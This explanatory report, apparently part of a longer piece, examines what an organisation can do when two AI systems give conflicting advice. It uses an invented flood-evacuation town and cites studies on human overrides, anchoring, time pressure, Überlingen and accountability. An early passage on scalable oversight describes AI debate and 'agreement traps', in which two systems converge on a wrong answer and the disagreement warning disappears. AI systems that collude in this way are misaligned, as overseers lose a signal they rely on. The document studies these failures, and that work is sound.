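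*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong.

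Judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is based on about 90 people and is not clearly better than a coin toss. If judges did equally well on disputes between two independent systems that are each 90% accurate, total accuracy would rise to only 91.4%.

Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident votes more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve their accuracy. Confidence was informative in this study, as judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A town could therefore have its engineer decide when he is confident and call a colleague when he isn't, provided it has checked that he is right more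 often when he is confident.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An organisation that wants to automate the judging would have to test its own model first.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the systems work together instead of trying to win. Each system reads the other's argument, looks for the specific premise or step on which they differ, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This repeats for up to five rounds. The judge receives the whole exchange and either checks the agreed answer or rules on any remaining disagreement.

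They tested this method on 620 difficult exam questions where two AI systems gave different answers and exactly one was right. Judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a debate. When each system explained its own answer without replying to the other, judges were right 57.0% of the time.

The proposal is meant to help human judges, but the judges in this experiment were small AI models that could answer few of the questions alone, so it is unknown how people would do. Jiang and colleagues also found that debate worked slightly better than collaboration for stronger AI judges.

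Always following the better system in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, more often than any of the judges' methods. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this simple priority rule would have been more accurate than collaboration (64.4% compared with 56.5%), but for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking it would have been less accurate (64.9% compared with 67.6%).

The judges also decided very little themselves. The two systems reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Most of the remaining errors were what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the system that started with the right answer gave it up. This is a serious drawback for an organisation that uses disagreement as a warning, because the systems end up agreeing on a wrong answer and no warning appears.

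A safer use of the idea might be to stop once the systems have found the source of their disagreement and give that question to a person, though nobody has tested this. For flood models, the suppliers would have to compare inputs, because the models can't argue with each other. Suppose the forecasts of 35% and 10% differ because the systems assume different amounts of rain have fallen over one tributary. The manager could then ask the duty engineer to check the rain gauges there, which he can do without seeing either forecast.

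## What if both recommendations are bad?

When two systems disagree and are about equally likely to be right, the manager needs a tie-breaker, but it helps only if one of the answers is worth choosing. Both may be wrong for a common reason, such as relying on the same faulty gauge, or both may have answered a different question from the one she faces. Choosing either one would then give her a bad plan, so somebody has to make a fresh decision.

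When two AI systems disagree on a question with three or more options, both can be wrong. If system A recommends taking the river road during a flood, system B recommends staying at home, and the best choice is the school on the hill, a person who may only pick between A and B will choose wrongly. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the river will top the levee, because one of the two conflicting answers must be right.

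How often two disagreeing systems are both wrong depends on how accurate they are. Suppose each picks the best of three options 90% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the other two. They will disagree 18.5% of the time, and both will be wrong in 1 of 37 disagreements. If each is right only 60% of the time, both will be wrong in 1 of 7 disagreements. Systems that tend to choose the same wrong option, as language models often do, will both be wrong more often, but those shared errors produce agreement.

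### Answering the wrong question

American courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that researchers often test these scores against re-arrests or new convictions, although many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on police resources. Judges also consider just punishment and deterrence when sentencing, which these scores don't measure. If two scores conflict, finding the more accurate one still won't determine the sentence.

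Services for homeless people have a similar problem. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes rules that give priority to the most vulnerable household, while managers may judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed. Judging caseworkers this way favours the household that would benefit most, which may not be the most vulnerable one. Two systems that rank households by vulnerability could disagree about every household, and neither ranking would show who would benefit most. In the town, both systems forecast whether the river will top the levee, but the care home might need to know whether its power will fail.

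### Signs to check tonight

The manager can't know at seven in the evening which forecast is right, but she can look for faults that don't depend on the outcome.

| Sign | Example in the town |
|---|---|
| A plan breaks a hard constraint | The plan needs 14 buses and the town has nine |
| The case lies outside the range in which anyone tested the systems | The river is higher than on any night in the test records |
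| Both systems use the same faulty input | The upstream gauge has shown exactly the same level since noon, despite the rain |
| Neither system had a decisive fact | A contractor left a gap in the barrier |

These signs justify different responses. A plan that needs 14 buses can be ruled out whatever the river does, but the other system's plan may still be sound. A record river level makes the systems' past accuracy poor evidence about tonight, but it doesn't make either forecast wrong. A stuck gauge may need only a corrected reading and another run, if there is time. Even that is unnecessary if the stuck reading is too low and the forecasts already justify evacuation, because correcting it would only strengthen the case.

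Contradictory reasoning is another sign that a recommendation may be bad. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers could override a highly accurate algorithm. Their overrides were much more likely to help when the algorithm's stated reasons conflicted. Showing officers those reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but they chose better cases to disagree about. Officers who disagreed too much made worse decisions.

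### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a statistical prediction in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data contained none, but everyone knows that a broken leg usually keeps people at home. Meehl thought people should override a formula when the situation was that clear, and very rarely otherwise.

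The gap in the barrier is a good candidate for a broken-leg exception because it is rare, an engineer can inspect it, and its effect on a flood is clear. A feeling that the river looks worse than last year does not qualify.

Some arithmetic shows that Meehl was right to be strict. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and 20 of its 100 errors are broken legs. A person who corrects those 20 and changes nothing else raises the score to 920. But if she also thinks she sees a broken leg in 60 ordinary cases, where the system is right about 92% of the time, she spoils about 55 right answers and corrects about five wrong ones. She finishes at 870, worse than if she had never intervened. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her overrides improve the score only when more than half of them are right.

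### What happens when people override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this on bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. The setting suits the question because the law gives these judges one measurable aim beyond releasing most defendants, which is to limit how many miss court or get arrested again before trial.

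A defendant in jail can't miss court, so the researchers had to estimate what detained people would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing strict and lenient judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being lenient.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden at random.

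An employer would struggle to pick out that 10% from their files. They had about as much experience as the other judges, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. Apparently, only a few judges found good reasons to override the algorithm, and most relied on facts that didn't justify doing so.

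*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Following a risk tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than human decisions did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. Showing the recommendations to the judge made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

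The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing and the Dane County study did not. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. Some of the tool's extra errors may therefore come from a harsh threshold, which is a choice about values, rather than from poor prediction.

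An expert can be much less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that no algorithm could extract from its data, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, even though the AI's predictions did not. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that small-business loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database.

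Getting people to save their overrides for such cases is difficult. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that tested a cap on overrides with 553 workers who restocked vending machines in China from an algorithm's orders. Workers who could override freely cut stock by 1.95%, but sales fell by 1.19%. Workers who could reduce the order for at most two products per machine cut stock by 1.28% without hurting sales, because they picked better products to override.

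A cap on overrides makes sense for crisps but looks dangerous for floods. Pokharel and colleagues work out how someone with a limited number of overrides should use them. With one override and two cases left, she should use it now only if the gain is at least as large as the gain she expects from saving it for the last case. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, she should be patient. Caseworkers in the St. Louis homelessness service deviated from the usual assignment most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain that pattern, but an emergency manager who had used her last override in March could not override a bad recommendation in November. The town would probably do better to require anyone who overrides to name a fact that a colleague can check, though none of these studies tested that.

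### Where a person's judgement is worth buying

Often nobody has time to judge the whole case afresh, so the manager has to choose which parts a person should examine. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) show why the size of the gap between answers is a poor guide to this choice. They studied gaps between an AI system and people, so applying their result to two AI systems is an inference.

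Suppose a system overestimates the time needed to clear the homes by two hours every night. The error is large, but anyone can subtract two hours, and asking the engineer adds nothing. The system also assumes every night that 40 residents need a lift. The real number varies between 10 and 70, so the assumption may be right on average, but only someone who phones the residents can find out tonight's number.

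In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about one factor is

β² × Var(r).

Here r is the part of the person's judgement that can't be predicted from the AI's output, Var(r) is how much r varies from case to case, and β is how strongly r is related to the outcome. If either Var(r) or β is zero, the question isn't worth asking.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models scored ten aspects of each paper, such as clarity and originality. The researchers predicted the reviewers' average overall score, on a ten-point scale, from the AI's scores plus human judgements of a few aspects. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the typical error was about 0.70 points. Human judgements of all ten aspects reduced it to 0.481, and the AI's scores plus human judgements of three aspects chosen by the rule reduced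 it to 0.475. When people could judge only two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule did. Choosing by relevance alone was often worse than choosing at random.

The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (the evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list of those three did just as well. The human judgements were also extracted by an AI from the same reviews whose scores the researchers were predicting, which inflates the results. When they predicted the other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still gave 89% to 94.5% of the improvement from all ten.

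The town's trigger, a difference of more than 20 points, has the weakness that Tan and colleagues describe. If system B comes out 25 points below system A on every wet night, the town will call the engineer out each time for a difference that everyone expected. A three-point difference could deserve more attention if an inspection might move both forecasts across the evacuation threshold.

But their rule can also miss broken legs. At the budgets they studied, it never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it and a factor that hardly varies looks worthless. The rule would overlook a levee barrier that is intact on almost every night for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend fixing some factors in advance for a person always to judge, and in their data, doing this for ethics reduced accuracy very little. Under this approach, the town would inspect the barrier before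 every flood, whether or not the forecasts differ.

### Why the fresh decision should go to someone else

People's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Man and machine* lists controlled experiments that found this effect in jurors and professional judges.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to take a weighted average of their own figure and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. This habit is especially harmful when the algorithm lacks a decisive fact, and it raised participants' prediction error by 20% to 61%.

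Suppose the duty engineer always averages his own estimate with the forecast. This is a mistake on a night when he has nothing to add to a good forecast, because he should simply accept it. Tonight the gap leads him to put the chance of a flood at 30%, and he then sees a forecast of 5%. The average is 17.5%, below the town's threshold, so 900 households stay at home because of a forecast he had good reason to reject.

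Recommendations can also sway people without anchoring them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge stands to lose from a decision, presumably because a lenient judge can point to the recommendation if the decision turns out badly.

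People also don't reliably intervene when they should. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In the Spanish experiments on judging guilt, people who had read a wrong assessment still judged badly after it was no longer on the screen.

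These experiments concern estimates and verdicts, not the invention of new plans. It takes a small inference to conclude that a manager who has spent an hour comparing the river road with staying put will be slower to think of the school. She should therefore tell the engineer about the problem but not about either system's plan. He needs to know how many people are on the low ground, which roads flood first, how many buses there are and that the barrier has a gap.

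If no one else is available, the manager could write down the relevant facts that neither system had, adjust for those and leave the rest alone. The demand-prediction experiments suggest this approach. Showing participants which facts the algorithm had used cut their error by 25%, and steering them to depart from its prediction only because of facts that they alone knew cut it by 34%. This works for a probability, but there is no sensible way to adjust a plan that sends everyone down a flooded road.

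Someone should check the new plan against the same hard constraints no matter who draws it up, because an engineer working at eleven at night can also forget that the town has only nine buses.

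## How does time pressure change the choice?

A tight deadline can be a reason to leave the AI systems out or to rely on them more. An engineer who starts his own plan at eleven at night may not finish it in time.

Leaving the AI systems out saves the time it takes to sort out their conflicting advice. If the emergency manager goes straight to the engineer, she doesn't have to read both forecasts, phone two suppliers, or explain to her staff why she believes one forecast over the other. Even after doing all that, she may know no more than when she started, like Tsuchiya and Baba's participants when five systems split three to two.

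But people are slow, and they make more mistakes when they hurry. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) point out in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* that most people need five or six seconds to compare two photographs of faces, while a computer needs a fraction of a second. Which argument is stronger in a given case depends on how much time people need and how much they have.

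### Time available and time required

This question arises at nuclear plants whenever safety depends on a manual action, such as starting a pump. In its guidance for reviewers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2016) accepts such an action only if the time available exceeds the time operators need by a margin.

Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would respond to the fault. To work out the time required, analysts break the job into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking that a valve is open. They estimate how long each step takes from interviews, past events, mock-ups or software models of human behaviour. The total includes diagnosis, communication, travel and the time to call in anyone who isn't on the minimum shift.

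People who did not make the estimate then check it. Finally, crews perform the action in real time on a plant simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must not exceed the time available. The result holds only while crews stay in practice, since people who suddenly have to take over from a machine may be much slower.

The NRC accepts a time margin long enough to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, reviewers look more closely and the estimate needs checking by at least two methods. If people can't do the job in time, the NRC tells the plant to consider automating it.

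In the invented town, the plan hands the case to the duty engineer at eight o'clock, and an evacuation order has to go out by one in the morning. That leaves 300 minutes. Suppose exercises have given these times:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reach the engineer and brief him | 20 |
| Drive to the levee | 25 |
| Inspect the gap in the barrier | 40 |
| Work through the gauge readings and radar | 35 |
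| Decide and tell the manager | 10 |
| Write and send the order | 20 |
| Total | 150 |

The worst single mistake might be driving to the wrong stretch of levee, which would add 60 minutes. The town therefore needs 210 minutes and has 300, so the latest safe time to hand over the case is half past nine. If the manager compares forecasts until half past ten, the engineer has exactly 150 minutes and no time to recover from a mistake.

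The time required and the time available are both uncertain, so a separate NRC report covers how to estimate the probability that the first will exceed the second. Suppose the engineer starts at half past nine. He has 210 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 45 because nobody knows exactly when the river will peak. His work takes 150 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, his spare time averages 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(45² + 40²), or about 60. He would be late about one night in six, even though the town had allowed for the worst single mistake. Starting at eight would reduce that to less than one night in a hundred.

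Suppose the river is rising faster and will peak at four. The order then has to go out by ten, only 120 minutes after the handover, so the unaided decision fails the test. Skipping the trip to the levee would save 65 minutes, but the engineer would then have little information that the forecasting systems lack.

### What haste does to people with AI advice

The main experiments on deadlines mostly found that people rely on the AI more when they are hurried. Each person had only one AI system at a time, so applying the results to the manager whose systems disagree is an inference.

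Hua and colleagues asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the result from a simulated face-recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs.

Much of this extra reliance was sensible. The paper's averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. Final answers were right 77.6% and 79.8% of the time, so the advice made up for more than half of the accuracy lost to haste. People would have done better still by copying the system every time. On pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer cut people's accuracy by 44% of its initial level after two seconds and by 31% after ten. That difference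 could be due to chance, because each person saw only two such pairs at each speed.

Specialists behaved similarly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Working alone, the staff were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the figures were 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown also raised the weight of the AI's figure in their final estimates from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of their own earlier estimate from 0.57 to 0.50.

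One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Staff judged whether images met that threshold, with and without a countdown. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments under each condition, so time pressure did not make this more likely. In those cases, their estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is weak evidence, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied widely. A laboratory should perhaps worry more that when staff changed their answer about the threshold to follow the AI, they went from right to wrong in 38 of 67 cases.

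Emergency medicine is closer to the manager's situation because information keeps arriving as the deadline approaches. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured patients. A voice read out the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it stopped to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. For the transfusion and brain surgery decisions, the odds of being right were 1.8 times as high with an AI summary and recommendations as with no AI, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The clinicians took no longer to decide. A summary alone made no significant difference.

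It is less clear whether the recommendations themselves helped. They appeared only when the voice stopped, and in a third of decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on to the next patient. The correctness of a recommendation also had no significant effect on the clinician's accuracy. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

Hurried people also seem to stick with whatever came first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 people logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens, some with a timer and some without. Under the timer, people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own worked faster than the other groups and followed its mistakes more often. The researchers saw no such pattern without the timer. In an earlier experiment with 159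 people, those who had worked against a timer largely kept their hurried habits after it was removed.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two older experiments that fit this explanation. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less able to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people answered first, and those with less time were less willing to switch to the AI's answer. Hua and colleagues' participants are an exception because they answered first and still switched more under pressure, but they had barely seen the faces and had unlimited time to reply. A hurried manager with two forecasts might well settle on the one she opened first.

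Very fast advice may have a similar effect even without a deadline. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people who got instant cues from an AI system were right 87.1% of the time when the cues were correct and 50.2% when they were false.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a task more like the manager's. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. Participants had seven documents, some of them untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Only some participants had a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents, and they had it for different parts of the task. The chatbot was based on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. The table shows participants' average essay scores, which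 mainly count valid arguments and references to sources.

| When people had the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 did best if they began alone. This reversal is statistically significant, but no single comparison with the group that never had the chatbot is significant. The scores measure how thoroughly people argued, which is only part of deciding well.

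Results were worst when people had 10 minutes and got the chatbot only near the end. In that group, 38% couldn't make effective use of it. An emergency plan that has staff work alone and then consult the AI "if there is time" risks the same problem. With 30 minutes, the one advantage of late access over no access was that it made people's arguments less one-sided.

On this evidence, a short deadline strengthens the case for using a single good AI system. Advice from one system takes little time and sometimes saves time. If two systems disagree and the manager has no time to choose between them, someone needs to have chosen one for her in advance.

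### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate so one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend.

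The controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS order at once. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the system said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, which may have confirmed the crew's decision to keep descending, as Learmount reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS order.

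By then the Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above it. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Either source of orders would have been good enough if both crews had obeyed it.

The investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, according to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. They also faulted the Swiss air traffic company, which for years had tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that the ambiguity led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the rules differently.

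The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets these rules, later made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. A rule to obey the controller would also have resolved the conflict, but TCAS was the better choice because it coordinates its orders between the aircraft, and a controller may not know about those orders. TCAS is not an AI system in the modern sense, and its order conflicted with a person's. Still, two AI systems that gave opposite orders with 36 seconds left would pose the same problem, and the crew would need to know beforehand which one to obey.

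### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

The story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, makes a rule to follow the machine look less attractive. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar showed nothing.

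If Petrov had accepted the machine's warning, he would have reported an attack to leaders who had only minutes to respond. He could decide quickly because he already had the facts he needed, whereas the duty engineer has to drive to the levee to gather the relevant facts.

The objection to drawing lessons from this story is that people remember it because Petrov was right. Few people tell stories about officers who correctly trusted a warning, or supervisors who dismissed a genuine alarm at a chemical plant. Being right also proves little about his judgement, because no warning of a nuclear missile attack has ever been genuine. An officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time.

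The same objection applies to Überlingen, which people remember because a crew that went against the machine died. A fair comparison of the two policies would have to count every time people overrode such systems, including the times when nothing happened. But the argument for the TCAS rule depends less on the outcome of one flight, because anyone can check that the units coordinate with each other and that the controller is not part of that exchange.

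The two cases also differ in how much time was left to correct a mistake. If Petrov had been wrong, ground radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later, when his superiors might still have been able to act, but the Tupolev's crew had no later chance to correct a mistake.

### Deciding, following a rule or buying time

A procedure for disagreements between AI systems has to separate three cases. In the first, people have more than enough time to decide unaided. The town is in this position if the river peaks at seven and the manager hands over the case by half past nine. The plan should state this deadline, because a manager absorbed in two forecasts is unlikely to work it out herself.

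In the second case, the town only has time to apply a rule it has already agreed on. For example, the plan could order an evacuation whenever the average of the two forecasts exceeds 20%, as it does tonight. The rule can also allow for known weaknesses, such as by lowering the threshold if anyone has reported a gap in the barrier. The bus company and the care home need to follow the same rule, because if the home waited for the engineer while the buses followed the forecasts, they would repeat the mistake made over Überlingen.

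In the third, the manager can buy time with a holding action, a reversible step that keeps both options open. On the night when the river peaks at four, the order has to go out by ten. At eight, she sends buses to the low ground, opens the school on the hill and asks residents to pack. If this cuts the time needed to clear the homes from six hours to four, the order can wait until midnight. The engineer then has 240 minutes for a job that needs 210, including the margin.

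In the earlier calculation, inspecting the gap was worth up to three-eighths of the cost of an evacuation. A holding action that makes the inspection possible is therefore worth taking if it costs less than that, including any money lost through the delay. Having buses wait and residents pack counts as a holding action because the buses can return to the depot and the residents can unpack. Driving the care home residents to the school would not count, because the journey itself might harm them.

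A holding action also needs an end time. If the engineer has not decided by midnight, the agreed rule should take effect. Otherwise the buses will sit outside the care home while the town stays put by default.

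## Who is accountable for the decision?

Suppose the town evacuates, a care home resident dies on the road, and the river never tops the levee. Investigators will want to know who decided and why. They can question the duty engineer if he decided unaided, or the councillors who adopted the agreed rule if it took effect at midnight. If the emergency manager read both forecasts and then chose, they can question her too, but she may not know how much the forecasts influenced her.

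### The case for deciding unaided

A person is accountable for a decision if other people can ask for the reasons, challenge them and impose consequences. A forecasting system can't resign or lose its licence. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) criticises how people assign blame after accidents, but accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society as humans can.

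Unaided decisions are easier to question. The engineer can explain that he put the chance of a flood at 30% because the gap in the barrier was deep and the upstream gauge was rising. The inquiry can check both facts and ask other engineers whether 30% was sensible. The manager might sincerely give the same reasons even if system A's 35% had mostly determined the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score, apparently without noticing.

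This problem arose in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without them. Green objects that if the scores may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, there is no reason to use them. It is also hard to verify afterwards that the sentence would have been the same. A judge who had written down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report would have had much better evidence for that claim.

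But being answerable doesn't make the engineer right. Suppose the two systems disagree in 18% of cases, the better one is right in 65% of those disputes, and the engineer is right in 60%. Letting him decide the disputes instead of following the better system results in 0.9 fewer correct decisions per 100 cases (0.18 × 5). People might accept that loss of accuracy to have a judge decide a prison sentence, but it is harder to defend to families whose relatives drowned.

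People can also be held accountable for a rule. If the council votes in public to evacuate whenever the average forecast exceeds 20%, residents can ask the councillors for their reasons and vote them out. Accountability therefore requires somebody to answer for the decision, but that person doesn't always have to decide unaided on the night.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure in an automated system they barely controlled. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

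One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. A presidential commission described wider failings but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running.

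The rules for approving equipment can have the same effect. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its pilots had to take over from the automation and failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American rules also make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft while software is flying it.

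A human-only path doesn't remove this danger and may even increase it, because everyone else can point out that the engineer decided alone. If he gets the case at half past eleven with a stuck gauge and no time to visit the levee, he is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. If he gets it at eight, he has time to inspect the barrier and can fairly be judged on how well he does it. He can't fairly be blamed for ignoring system A's 35%, because the town kept it from him, and the people who wrote the procedure have to answer for that choice.

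Disagreement between AI systems makes unfair blame more likely. Whether or not the river tops the levee, one system's advice will look right afterwards. Even if the manager's decision was sensible given what she knew, anyone who wants to blame her will have a printout of the opposite advice.

Elish's argument has limits, some of which she points out. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, and automation has made flying much safer overall. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and doesn't examine legal liability in detail. It relies on a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

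People sometimes blame the machine's maker instead. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this happened partly because the accidents came to light slowly, so investigators had already found the software fault by the time the public heard about the accidents. The technicians also had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned.

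A flood is more like the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the backup driver. Investigators reported only two months later that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's original automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. The town should expect people to decide who is to blame before anyone has examined the forecasting systems.

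### Human oversight as an excuse

Green argues more broadly that people can't reliably oversee government algorithms in the ways policies require, and that these policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. He examined 41 policy documents on such oversight, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some emphasise human discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

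Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false match by the police department's facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although he had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In principle, a system with that record could still produce useful leads if officers checked each one carefully. But the department's leaders chose a tool that depended on such checking, so Green holds them and the suppliers more responsible than the officers.

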